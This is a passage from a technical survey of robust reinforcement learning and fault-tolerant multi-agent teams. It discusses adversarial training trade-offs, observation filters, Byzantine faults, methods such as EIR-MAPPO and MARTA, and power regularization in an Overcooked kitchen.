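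Whether the robust policy is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If each episode includes either the worst attack or none, the robust policy has the higher average return only when attacks occur in more than 44% of episodes for Ant, 52% for Hopper, 73% for Walker and 74% for HalfCheetah. Few robots face attacks that often, but average return can understate the case for robustness if one failure could injure someone or destroy the robot.

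The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. In a model used by Li and colleagues, the adversary can show the agent only false states that call for the same action as the true one, and a policy exists that is best both with and without attacks. This is consistent with the 2020 proof by Zhang and colleagues that there may be no single policy that is best from every state, because their adversary could also hide differences that matter, such as whether an aisle is safe or blocked, which forces a trade-off.

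Even in the restricted model, training may not find the best policy. Li and colleagues proved, under assumptions about how smoothly the returns change, that robust training approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, but this policy may be far from the best one. In their example with two states and two actions, robust training can stop at a policy that improves on the worst policy by less than half as much as ordinary training does. The size of the loss on the simulated robots was measured, not proved, and other training methods might reduce it.

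They argue that the strongest adversary creates many such stopping points. An odd result for Hopper fits this explanation. An attack raised the robust policy's average return from 2,101 to 3,156, which suggests that training had settled on a policy with obvious room for improvement, although returns varied widely between runs. Their remedy, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training and also draws on ordinary training. They report that it consistently did better than training against the strongest adversary.

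Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also adjust the adversary, but separately for each situation. Suppose the only route to a goal crosses a narrow bridge. An attack that is harmless on open ground could make the crossing impossible, and the agent would then learn only to stay away. Schott and colleagues therefore require every attack to leave part of the reward within reach. If $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best value possible without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best value possible under the strongest one, the best value under a permitted attack must satisfy

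$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \beta\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on performance without an attack. Suppose one route is worth 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, while a safer route is worth 8 and 6. If permitted attacks can reduce each route to its lower value, the weighted values are $2 + 8\beta$ and $6 + 2\beta$, so the agent should take the safer route when $\beta$ is below 2/3.

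In a small grid world, an agent trained against the full worst case avoided the path to the goal, while one trained with $\beta = 0.3$ reached it. For larger problems, the method trains a network to predict the return at each attack strength and uses those predictions to choose the strength of the next attack. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of $\beta$ preserved ordinary performance and made agents robust to a wide range of attack strengths. The resulting policies did better than those trained with attacks of fixed or random strength.

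### Defences added after training

Filtering a trained agent's observations is much less work than retraining it. Mohan and colleagues included such filters in their RoAd-RL tests on the lunar lander and the motorway. They measured each agent's return at attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and combined the results into one score. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it had without an attack or a defence. The table gives examples for agents trained with DQN and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC).

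| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of last three observations | Rounded observations | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, fast gradient sign | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| Lander, SAC, projected gradient descent | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Motorway, DQN, fast gradient sign | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Motorway, SAC, projected gradient descent | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

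Averaging recent observations helped the SAC lander most, but it nearly halved the score of the SAC driver, which the attack had not harmed. Acting on an average of the last three observations makes a driver react late. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless describe this defence as consistently strong in their abstract. The detector, which replaces suspicious observations with older ones, harmed both landers far more than the attacks did. Adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, a weak form of randomised smoothing, lowered the scores of both landers in the table, and Mohan and colleagues computed no certificate for it.

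Even the good scores are probably too high. The toolkit computes each attack from the undefended policy and applies the filter afterwards, so the attacks never account for the defence. RoAd-RL also doesn't yet include adversarial training or certified defences, so it can't be used to compare the filters with those methods.

### Attacks outside the budget

A stronger attack within the budget can overturn a test result but not a correct proof. Defences with only test results have repeatedly failed this way. The 2021 attack defeated smoothed policies, and new ring attacks beat retrained versions of KataGo. However, a proof covers only attacks within the budget, which a real adversary may exceed.

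In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Before a game began, an attacker could put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The agents still saw the kitchen accurately, and the new layout could have arisen in normal play, but the changes cut their rewards significantly. Wang and Liu also found that existing robust training methods, designed for other attacks, might not be suitable for this one.

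Ordinary adversarial training can also fail here, because an agent that gets no reward in the altered kitchen has no successes to learn from. Wang and Liu first trained agents to act in altered kitchens much as they had in the normal one, then continued with reinforcement learning in both. This made the agents much more robust and sometimes improved their play in the normal kitchen. However, the agents could train for the misplaced onion only after someone had thought of it.

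## Why do attacks give a reason to build teams that survive a failed member?

Even the best available defences leave a trained agent open to attacks that nobody anticipated. If its teammates depend on it, one successful attack can defeat the whole team. This is a reason to make the team itself able to withstand failures. The argument has three steps:

1. No known defence stops every attack, so some member of a team will eventually depart from its intended policy.
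2. A faulty member harms the team through its behaviour, whether an attack, a breakdown or a change of incentives caused that behaviour.
3. A team that limits the harm from any such behaviour therefore has protection against all three causes at once.

The last step is the hardest in practice, because a team that copes with one kind of misbehaviour may not cope with another.

### Will some attacks succeed?

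The claim that no known defence stops every attack rests on experience rather than proof. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier still gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack, retrained versions of KataGo kept losing to new ring attacks, and randomised smoothing only gives guarantees against perturbations up to a stated size. Perfect defences exist for very small games, such as choosing at random in rock-paper-scissors. But nobody can list everything an adversary might try against a large neural network in an open environment, so it is reasonable to plan for some attacks to succeed.

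Teams need some fault tolerance even without attackers, because robots break down. Attacks strengthen the case because an attacker can target the most important member at the worst moment, and may be able to disable several members at once.

### Does the cause of a fault matter?

In a Markov game, the next state and the reward depend on what the agents do, not on why they do it. Suppose member $i$ departs from its intended policy and in effect follows $\tilde{\pi}^i$, while its teammates follow $\pi^{-i}$. The team's return is then $J(\tilde{\pi}^i, \pi^{-i})$, whether member $i$ has a dead battery, a doctored camera image or a new owner. A team can tolerate any single faulty member if

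$$\min_i \min_{\tilde{\pi}^i} J(\tilde{\pi}^i, \pi^{-i}) \ge b$$

where $b$ is the lowest acceptable return. This condition covers every cause, because it holds for every possible $\tilde{\pi}^i$.

The cause of a failure affects how many members fail together. If five robots break down independently, each with probability 5%, the chance that all five fail at once is about one in three million. But if they run similar networks, a single adversarial sticker might stop all five. A guarantee that the team can survive one faulty member would then be useless. Robots with different kinds of sensors might be less likely to fail together.

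The cause of a fault also affects how long it lasts. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish robustness, the reward a team earns while a disturbance continues, from resilience, the reward it earns when it starts from the disturbed state after the disturbance has stopped. In their case studies, some teams had only robustness and others only resilience. A robot that reboots after a minute mainly tests its team's resilience, while a captured robot that keeps interfering tests robustness.

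### An assembly line and five lone workers

Suppose five agents can either work separately or form an assembly line. Without failures, they produce a total of 1 unit separately and 1.2 units on the line, but the line stops if any agent fails.

If each agent fails independently with probability 5%, all five work with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$, so the line's expected output is $1.2 \times 0.774 \approx 0.93$. Separate agents lose only the output of those that fail, so they average 0.95. The table also includes a third design, in which the agents run the line while all five work and switch to working separately when one fails.

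| Design | No failures | Each agent fails with probability 5% | An attacker disables one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Separate agents | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Line that splits up after a failure | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

The line and the separate agents have the same average output at a failure rate of about 4.5%. At a rate of 1%, the line averages 1.14 and the separate agents 0.99, so someone who considered only breakdowns would choose the line. An attack changes the comparison because it makes a failure certain. If an attacker disables one agent on a fraction $q$ of days and nothing else goes wrong, the line averages $1.2(1-q)$ and the separate agents average $1 - 0.2q$. The separate agents do better when $q$ is above 20%, or above about 16% with a 1% breakdown rate as well. The possibility of an attack therefore doesn't by itself rule out the line, unless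 a day without any output would be a disaster.

The line that splits up does at least as well as the other two designs in every column. In the middle column, it earns $1.2 \times 0.774$ from days when everyone works and $0.95 - 0.774$ from the remaining days, for a total of 1.10. But its agents must notice a failure immediately, and each must be able to do the whole job alone.

The 0.80 figure applies when the disabled agent does nothing. A hostile agent could jam the conveyor or get in the other four workers' way, and they might then produce much less.

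### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

In a crash fault, an agent stops permanently. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including stop, so a guarantee against Byzantine faults also covers crashes. Many real faults fall in between. *MA-Mesh* (2026), for example, tests teams of language models by halting agents so that they return nothing, or by corrupting their instructions or the messages they exchange.

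The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If the generals can't sign their messages, $n$ of them can guarantee agreement despite $f$ traitors only if

$$n > 3f$$

Three robots can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose robot A tells B to lift, but C tells B that A said to wait. B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave conflicting orders. With a fourth robot, D, the three that receive orders can compare all three versions and follow the majority. One liar among them can't change the majority, and if A is the traitor, the others still see the same set of orders and make the same choice. Signing the orders removes this limit because C can no longer forge one from A.

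This result doesn't transfer directly to agents that act in a shared world. The generals' traitors do harm only through messages, and the loyal generals can outvote them. Three robots can agree to ignore a hostile fourth, but it can still block the aisle. Votes also can't replace a missing member's work, such as lifting one end of a heavy load. Other teams can survive losing most of their members. If four of the five separate agents crash, the last one still produces 0.20. The number of faults a team can tolerate therefore depends on its task, and there is no general fraction like one third.

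The classical ideas apply more directly when agents share information instead of a workspace. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) presents a method by which agents learning together over a network converge to the optimal value functions with probability 1 despite "edge attacks", a restricted form of the Byzantine model. The guarantee covers only what the agents learn and doesn't limit the damage a traitor could do afterwards through its actions.

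### Does tolerating random faults help against chosen ones?

If crashes are the only fault, the average loss gives a loose limit on the worst loss. When each of $N$ members is equally likely to crash and a crash never helps the team, the worst crash contributes $1/N$ of its loss to the average, so the worst loss is at most $N$ times the average. A team of five that loses 4% of its return from an average crash could lose as much as 20% when an attacker picks the most important member. The difference can be larger still if the attacker also chooses when the crash happens.

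For an agent that keeps acting, the gap can be enormous. An agent that picks uniformly among $k$ actions for $T$ steps has only a $1/k^T$ chance of producing any particular sequence, so the strongest general limit is

$$\text{worst loss} \le k^T \times \text{average loss from random actions}$$

With five actions and ten steps, there are $k^T$, or about 9.8 million, possible action sequences. A team could therefore do very well against random behaviour even if one of those sequences would make it fail.

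The gap was small for the StarCraft II team that needed its affected member, but very large in You Shall Not Pass, where an opponent that moved at random almost never won.

Li, Mao and colleagues compared faults in 82,620 experiments. They trained teams for 18 simulated tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, and tried 34 versions of the training settings. They then disturbed the agents' observations, actions or environment in 13 ways. To disturb actions, they substituted random or hostile choices 10% of the time for every agent, or 20% of the time for a single agent.

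A team's results under two disturbances were more closely related when both were of the same kind, such as two disturbances of actions. A team that was robust to changed actions could still fail when one agent received false observations. Teams that withstood small disturbances of every agent also didn't reliably withstand a larger disturbance of one agent. Teams that did better without disturbances tended to do better under mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more damaging.

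These correlations compare teams with each other, so they don't limit how much any team can lose. A team could rank first against both random and hostile actions and still lose most of its return to the hostile ones. The affected agent also kept control of at least 80% of its actions, so the interference was much milder than a complete takeover. Still, the results are a serious problem for the third step of the argument. A guarantee that held whatever the affected agent did would cover every cause of failure, but training against a few kinds of fault doesn't provide that guarantee.

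### Attention that discounts faulty agents

One way to train for faults is to let each agent learn whose information to use. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, did this with attention, a part of a neural network that assigns weights to its sources of information. From agent $i$'s data, the network computes a list of numbers $q_i$, called a query, and from each other agent $j$'s data it computes a key $k_j$. Apart from a scaling factor, the weight on agent $j$ is

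$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_r e^{q_i \cdot k_r}}$$

A large product of query and key gives a large weight. If the products for three teammates are 2, 2 and −3, their weights are about 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3%, so the third teammate has almost no influence. Geng and colleagues used these weights in the network that estimates each agent's value during training and called the method FT-Attn.

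The test used three agents that had to reach three landmarks, but only one agent could see the landmarks' true positions. That agent stayed the same throughout training ("fixed"), could change between episodes ("alternating"), or was whichever agent was closest to the centre of the map ("dynamic"). The table gives average rewards over 1,000 episodes, and values closer to zero are better. MADDPG is a standard method for training teams, and MADDPG-M is a version that also learns which agents should share their observations.

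| Method | Fixed | Alternating | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, no sharing | −54.00 | −58.67 | −63.44 |
| All observations shared | −39.95 | −51.42 | −60.98 |
| MADDPG-M | −39.73 | −43.34 | −43.91 |
| FT-Attn | −40.89 | −42.75 | −42.48 |
| Ideal sharing, set by the researchers | −39.26 | −43.44 | −41.25 |

DDPG, a single-agent method and the fifth baseline, did about as badly as MADDPG. In the two harder cases, FT-Attn did much better than sharing everything, which shows that selecting information helps. But it led MADDPG-M by only 0.6 and 1.4 points in those cases, with standard deviations of more than 7, and MADDPG-M did better in the fixed case. Geng and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of robots taken over by hackers, but every fault in their test was an inaccurate observation, and no agent was hostile. They also did not test kinds of fault that were absent from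 training.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied crashes rather than attacks. Three agents chased a moving target, and one could crash, losing its ability to move, see and communicate. A team trained with MADDPG on fault-free runs completed 87.2% of its tasks when no agent crashed, but only 38.2% when one crashed at the fifth step. The two remaining agents reached the corner where the target was, then wandered around there until it escaped.

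The AACFT method uses attention both to estimate values and to choose actions. When an agent crashes, the program replaces its observation in the value network's input with an unusually large number, and its action with zero. Each survivor's observation also labels every teammate as normal, out of range or faulty. The survivors therefore learn only how to respond to a crash and don't have to infer it from a teammate's behaviour, but they would have no such label for a hostile agent.

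AACFT also replays the most difficult training experiences more often. Crashes happen at different times and to different agents, so without this step training would mostly repeat the moments before a crash, which are all similar. In the hardest task, where the survivors had to stop patrolling and pursue whoever had disabled their teammate, agents trained with attention alone learned no effective strategy.

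Shi and colleagues then tested AACFT with crashes at different times, running 2,000 episodes for each time. It completed 78.9% of tasks after a crash at the fifth step and 84.1% without a crash. They don't say which of their tasks this test used, so the comparison with 38.2% is rough.

In three tasks, Shi and colleagues compared AACFT with MADDPG trained on crashes, a version of MADDPG with separate value networks for each crash, and M3DDPG. The version with separate networks beat AACFT in one case, and ordinary MADDPG came close in one task, but AACFT did better overall. M3DDPG, which trains each agent against small worst-case changes in its teammates' actions, did worse than AACFT in every task. Li, Mao and colleagues also point out that M3DDPG's agents can fail when a single teammate departs far from its policy. Shi and colleagues varied the timing of the crash and which agent crashed,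 but left other types of fault for future work.

### Beliefs about who is Byzantine

A surviving agent usually has to work out from behaviour whether a teammate has failed. In the earlier example of two robots and a heavy load, a robot should keep trying to lift as long as the chance that its partner has failed is below 80%. Suppose that chance is 5% at first, and that a working partner arrives in any given minute with probability 90%. After one minute without an arrival, Bayes' rule gives

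$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 34\%$$

After two minutes, the probability has risen from 5% to about 84%, so the robot should switch to light loads. If it never updated the probability, it would wait forever.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, built this kind of reasoning into training. At the start of each episode, chance assigns every agent a type, cooperative or Byzantine, and the agents can't see each other's types. If $\theta$ is the full list of types and $H$ is what an agent has observed and done so far, the agent's policy aims for

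$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)} \Big[ \min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s) \Big]$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the Byzantine agent's policy, and $V_\theta$ is the team's value when the types are $\theta$. Each agent prepares for the worst behaviour from a Byzantine teammate, but gives more weight to the types that fit what it has observed. Older methods kept the type probabilities fixed, which can make agents too suspicious of healthy teammates.

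Applying Bayes' rule exactly would require knowing the other agents' policies, so the method, called EIR-MAPPO, trains a network to estimate $p(\theta \mid H)$, using the true types as training labels. An adversary controls the Byzantine agent and learns faster than the team. Li, Guo and colleagues proved that, with exact beliefs, such a policy eventually does at least as well against the worst adversary as one with fixed probabilities. The proof applies after the agents have had unlimited time to identify the culprit, and a short battle may end before they do.

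Their tests covered a small matrix game, a foraging game with four agents, and a StarCraft II battle of four units against three. They froze each trained team, then trained a new adversary to control each member in turn. EIR-MAPPO performed about as well as a version that knew the true types, and without an attack it performed about as well as MAPPO, the method it extends. The other baselines were MADDPG, M3DDPG, RMAAC (designed for false observations), and a version of EIR-MAPPO without beliefs. In StarCraft II, a hostile unit lured two MADDPG units away from the battle, leaving the last one to face three enemies. EIR-MAPPO's units kept focusing fire on one enemy at a time.

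The researchers also tested faults the team had not met in training, including a member that acted at random, false observations, and adversaries trained against other teams. Averaged over all the disturbances, EIR-MAPPO's reward was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft II. The researchers argue that it copes with false observations because these cause wrong actions, which it has learned to handle. But what it has learned helps only the deceived agent's teammates. Li, Mao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later described EIR-MAPPO as still vulnerable to false observations. Both findings could be correct if false observations reduce EIR-MAPPO's reward by less than they reduce the other methods', but still by a lot.

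All this assumes that a single agent is Byzantine and that the fault does not move to another agent during an episode.

### Choosing when and where to cause a fault

Training needs faults to learn from, and random ones may rarely happen when they matter. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, therefore trained a program to choose them. In their method, MARTA, a "Switcher" decides at each step whether to cause a malfunction and in which agent. A second program, the "Adversary", then controls that agent, with either random or deliberately harmful actions. The Switcher tries to maximize

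$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c \, \mathbf{1}_t\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward and $\mathbf{1}_t$ is 1 if the Switcher causes a malfunction and 0 otherwise. Each malfunction costs it $c$. If a fault would cost the team 6 at a busy junction and 1 in an empty aisle, a Switcher with $c = 2$ would act only at the junction. With $c$ near zero, it would cause faults almost constantly, and the team could become too cautious. Another version replaces the cost with a fixed budget of malfunctions and gives the Switcher the number remaining, so that it can save them for later.

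In a game where agents drive through a road network, the Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections, entrances and exits. In a pursuit game, training with random faults instead of the Switcher's gave much worse results, so the choice of faults matters.

Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and VDN without changing either method's networks. The table gives average returns with malfunctions, over three training runs.

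| Game | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Pursuit | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft II, 3 units | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft II, 8 units | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |

MARTA raised the average in every row, but the largest gain, 116.7% for VDN with three StarCraft II units, is one of the least certain because VDN's return there was 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14. MARTA can also slow learning. In the traffic game, QMIX with MARTA finished with a better return, but its total return over training was 42% worse.

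In the pursuit game, a version of MARTA based on MADDPG did better than both MADDPG and M3DDPG. Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO in four games. The two did about equally well when the same agent could malfunction in training and in testing. MARTA did better in all four games when, unlike in training, any agent could malfunction at any step during testing. This second comparison tested the methods on unfamiliar faults, though the main changes were which agent malfunctioned and when. It also violated EIR-MAPPO's assumption that the same agent stays faulty throughout an episode.

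Mguni and colleagues designed MARTA for malfunctions such as stuck motors and corrupted controllers, not for a teammate that plans to mislead the others. They proved that training converges to the best worst-case value when the agents' values are stored in tables, and that a version with simple linear estimates also converges. Neither proof covers the deep networks used in the experiments. They also generated harmful faults by favouring actions with low estimated values, so a saboteur that practised against the finished team, as the adversaries in Go did, might find more harmful actions.

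## Does limiting teammates' power over an agent's reward make a team more robust?

EIR-MAPPO and MARTA prepare a team for faults by making its members fail during training. Another approach is to make each member depend less on the others. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) measure how much harm each co-player could do to an agent, and train the agent to give up some reward to reduce that potential harm. They argue that this protects against breakdowns, attacks and changed incentives at once.

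### Power as the cost of one hostile action

Suppose every agent follows its usual policy, except that co-player $j$ takes one action chosen to hurt agent $i$ and then goes back to normal. The resulting loss to agent $i$ is $j$'s 1-step adversarial power over it:

$$\text{power}(i,j \mid s,\pi) = U_i^{\text{task}}(\pi \mid s) - \min_{a_j} Q_i(s, a_j)$$

The task utility $U_i^{\text{task}}(\pi \mid s)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ under the joint policy $\pi$. $Q_i(s,a_j)$ is agent $i$'s expected return if co-player $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$ but everyone otherwise follows $\pi$. If a robot expects a return of 10, and its partner's most harmful single move would cut that to 7, the partner's power is 3. A co-player has no power over an agent if all of the co-player's actions leave the agent with the same expected return, however low.

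This is a worst-case measure, and it counts only harm. The measure in *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) also counts a player's capacity to help another, and averages over the preferences that the other players might have. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies people who rely on an adviser, also uses the worst case. It defines a person's power by what they could still achieve whatever the adviser told them, and cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a person subject to someone else's arbitrary power is unfree even if that power is never used. A worst-case measure suits fault tolerance for a similar reason, since a teammate that has been reliable may later be hijacked.

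Power regularization subtracts a penalty for power from the task utility. With two agents, the objective is

$$U_i(\pi \mid s) = U_i^{\text{task}}(\pi \mid s) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \text{power}(i,j \mid s_t,\pi)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over the states that the agents visit from $s$ onwards when everyone follows $\pi$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent should give up to reduce power by one unit.

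### The Attack-Defense game

Li and Dennis illustrate the trade-off with a one-step game. An agent that plays $X$ earns 3, or nothing if its opponent plays $Z$. An agent that plays $Y$ earns 2 whatever the opponent does. Two agents that care only about reward both play $X$.

The opponent's power over an agent that plays $X$ is $3 - 0 = 3$, and its power over one that plays $Y$ is zero. The penalized scores are therefore

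$$U(X) = 3 - 3\lambda, \qquad U(Y) = 2$$

and $Y$ is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. In this game, $\lambda$ has a simple meaning. If the opponent plays $Z$ with probability $q$, an agent that plays $X$ earns $3(1-q)$ on average, so the penalized agent behaves as if it expected an attack with probability $\lambda$.

A larger version offers several levels of caution. The last column follows from comparing the penalized scores.

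| Action | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Power | Best when $\lambda$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

With more than two agents, the designer must also decide how to combine the power of different co-players. Li and Dennis use the mean in their experiments and leave the best choice open. Their Coin Division game illustrates a drawback of the mean. One agent divides five coins among several bins. A coin in its private bin is worth 1 to it, while a coin in a bin shared with one other agent is worth 2 if that agent accepts and nothing if it refuses. The other agents accept 90% of the time.

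If the divider puts four coins in a bin shared with agent 1, that agent's power is $4 \times 2 \times 0.9 = 7.2$. If it puts two coins in a bin shared with agent 1 and two in a bin shared with agent 2, each of those agents has a power of 3.6. The mean power over the three co-players is 2.4 in both cases, so the penalty gives the divider no reason to avoid depending on a single agent. A penalty on the largest individual power would favour the split.

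### Why the penalty has to apply in every state

Penalizing power only in the starting state would leave a team vulnerable after a teammate has misbehaved. A hostile action can put the team in a state that normal play never reaches. The agent's plan for that state affects its score at the start only through the return it would get after the hostile action. A higher return there means the teammate had less power at the start, so the best plan is to maximize task reward and ignore any further danger. A team of cautious lone workers would then respond to a failure by forming an assembly line with the agent that had just failed. Li and Dennis write that the agent would "gain trust in potentially adversarial coplayers".

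They therefore require the agent to optimize the penalized objective from every state, including states that only a hostile action can reach. This way, an agent that has just seen a failure must still consider how much reward it could lose to another.

Taken literally, this requirement can be impossible to meet. Suppose an episode normally ends with a reward of 10, but a hostile action by the co-player would put both agents in the Attack-Defense game. At the start of the episode, planning to play $X$ in that game is better, because it leaves the co-player with a power of $10 - 3 = 7$ instead of 8. Once the agents are in the game, $Y$ is better for any $\lambda$ above 1/3. The definition of a power-regularized best response requires a single policy that is best from both states, and no such policy exists here.

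Li and Dennis's proof uses a weaker condition, which requires the agent's choice in each state to be the best one given what it will do in all the other states. In the example, this condition selects $Y$, which keeps the agent careful after a failure. The weaker condition is probably preferable in practice.

### The p-adversarial game

Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee a stable set of policies when every agent penalizes power. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game where players can randomize and payoffs are fixed, but the penalty depends on the players' policies. Li and Dennis address this by turning the penalty into the actions of extra players, in what they call the p-adversarial game.

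The game starts in some state $s$ and lasts $T$ steps. One agent $i$, chosen at random, receives rewards. With probability $p$, the episode includes one hostile action. If it does, one of the $T$ steps is chosen uniformly at random, and one co-player is also chosen at random. At that step, an adversary picks the co-player's action to minimize agent $i$'s return. The co-player then resumes its usual policy.

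The paper states that agent $i$'s expected return in this game equals its penalized objective when $p = \lambda$. A direct calculation gives a different answer. To keep it simple, take $\gamma = 1$ and two agents. Without a hostile action, the expected return is $U_i^{\text{task}}(\pi \mid s)$. A hostile action at step $t$ lowers it by the co-player's power in the state the agents have reached, $s_t$. Each step has probability $p/T$ of being the hostile one, so the expected return is

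$$U_i^{\text{task}}(\pi \mid s) - \frac{p}{T} \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \text{power}(i,j \mid s_t,\pi)\Big]$$

This equals the penalized objective when $p = \lambda T$. The intermediate lines of the printed proof give the hostile action a weight of $\lambda/T$, but the last line replaces it with $\lambda$. The stated result $p = \lambda$ is exact only for $T = 1$, apart from trivial cases such as a co-player with no power.

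The difference is large in long games. Suppose two agents play the Attack-Defense game 105 times in a row. Playing $X$ throughout earns 315 if nobody attacks, and the opponent's power adds up to 315. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalized score is $315 - 0.4 \times 315 = 189$, so the agent prefers $Y$, which earns 210. But a single hostile action reduces the reward from playing $X$ by only 3, so $X$ would earn 312 even if one were certain to happen.

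Because the probability $p$ cannot exceed 1, the corrected equivalence covers only values of $\lambda$ up to $1/T$. For an episode of 105 steps, this limit is about 0.0095. Using a larger $\lambda$ amounts to assuming that the agent faces many hostile actions per episode and that the losses from them add up.

Equilibria of the weaker kind still exist. If later behaviour is fixed, an agent's penalized objective in each state is a concave function of its own action probabilities for any $\lambda \ge 0$. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in that state, and working backwards from the last step extends the result to the whole game.

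### Two ways to train for less power

Li and Dennis offer two algorithms. Both update the policies with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change a policy, and both train an adversary for each co-player. Each adversary learns to pick the single action that most reduces the agent's estimated value.

Sample-Based Power Regularization, or SBPR, inserts hostile actions into the training games:

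1. Choose one agent to learn and a co-player to disrupt it.
2. At every step, let the learner act normally. Let the adversary choose the co-player's action with probability $p = \lambda$, independently of earlier steps, and otherwise let the co-player follow its usual policy.
3. Update the learner's policy and value estimates from these games.
4. Swap the roles and repeat, then train the adversaries. Each adversary acts for one step, and its reward is the drop in the agent's estimated value.

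This resembles action-robust training, except that the adversary replaces a teammate's actions instead of the agent's own. The p-adversarial game allows at most one hostile action per episode, whereas SBPR inserts about 26 in an episode of 105 steps with $\lambda = 0.25$. When hostile actions are rare, power at each step has a weight of about $\lambda$, as the objective requires.

Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation, or PRIM, leaves the co-player's actions alone and changes the reward:

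1. Play a normal game, and at each step compute the reward plus the agent's estimated value of the next state.
2. Reset the simulator to the state before that step. Keep the agent's action, but replace the co-player's with the adversary's choice, and compute the same quantity.
3. Subtract the second result from the first to estimate the co-player's power.
4. Subtract $\lambda$ times this power from the agent's reward for the step.
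5. Update the agent's policy and value estimates, swap the roles, and then train the adversaries as in SBPR.

PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state and try a different action, which is impossible in a physical warehouse. Li and Dennis suggest that a learned simulator might work instead. PRIM also needs good value estimates for states that normal play never reaches, so Li and Dennis start many training games from random states.

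In the larger Attack-Defense game and Coin Division, both algorithms found the best action for every value of $\lambda$ tried between 0 and 1.

### A kitchen with a shared pot

The main experiments use a version of Overcooked in which one cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. A soup needs three onions or three tomatoes and earns the team a reward of 20. Each cook has a distant private pot, and both can use a closer pot in the middle. Neither cook can take an ingredient out of a pot, so one tomato in the shared pot spoils an onion soup.

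In 105 steps, the team can make nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot and the other a private one. It makes eight if both use private pots, and seven if they work as an assembly line at the shared pot. The nine-soup plan earns the most, but the cook at the private pot walks past the shared pot with an ingredient in hand and could ruin the other cook's soup with one action.

The table gives averages over five training runs with $\lambda = 0.25$. Power is the total over an episode.

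| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

PRIM reduced reward by 10% and power over each agent by about 60%. The lost reward is close to the difference between nine soups and eight, which suggests the cooks had moved to their private pots. SBPR did about as well for agent 1 but worse for agent 0, where its results also varied more between runs.

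The cooks still had some power over each other's returns because they share one reward. When one cook wastes a step making its own soup, the other's return falls too. A teammate can therefore lower an agent's return by ceasing to contribute, even if the agent keeps its distance.

Li and Dennis also tested which parts of PRIM mattered. Replacing the learned adversary with a search over all six actions made little difference. They had expected this, because the learned adversary is mainly meant to save computation in larger games. Computing returns by playing out each game instead of using value estimates was so slow that the agents learned nothing in the allotted time.

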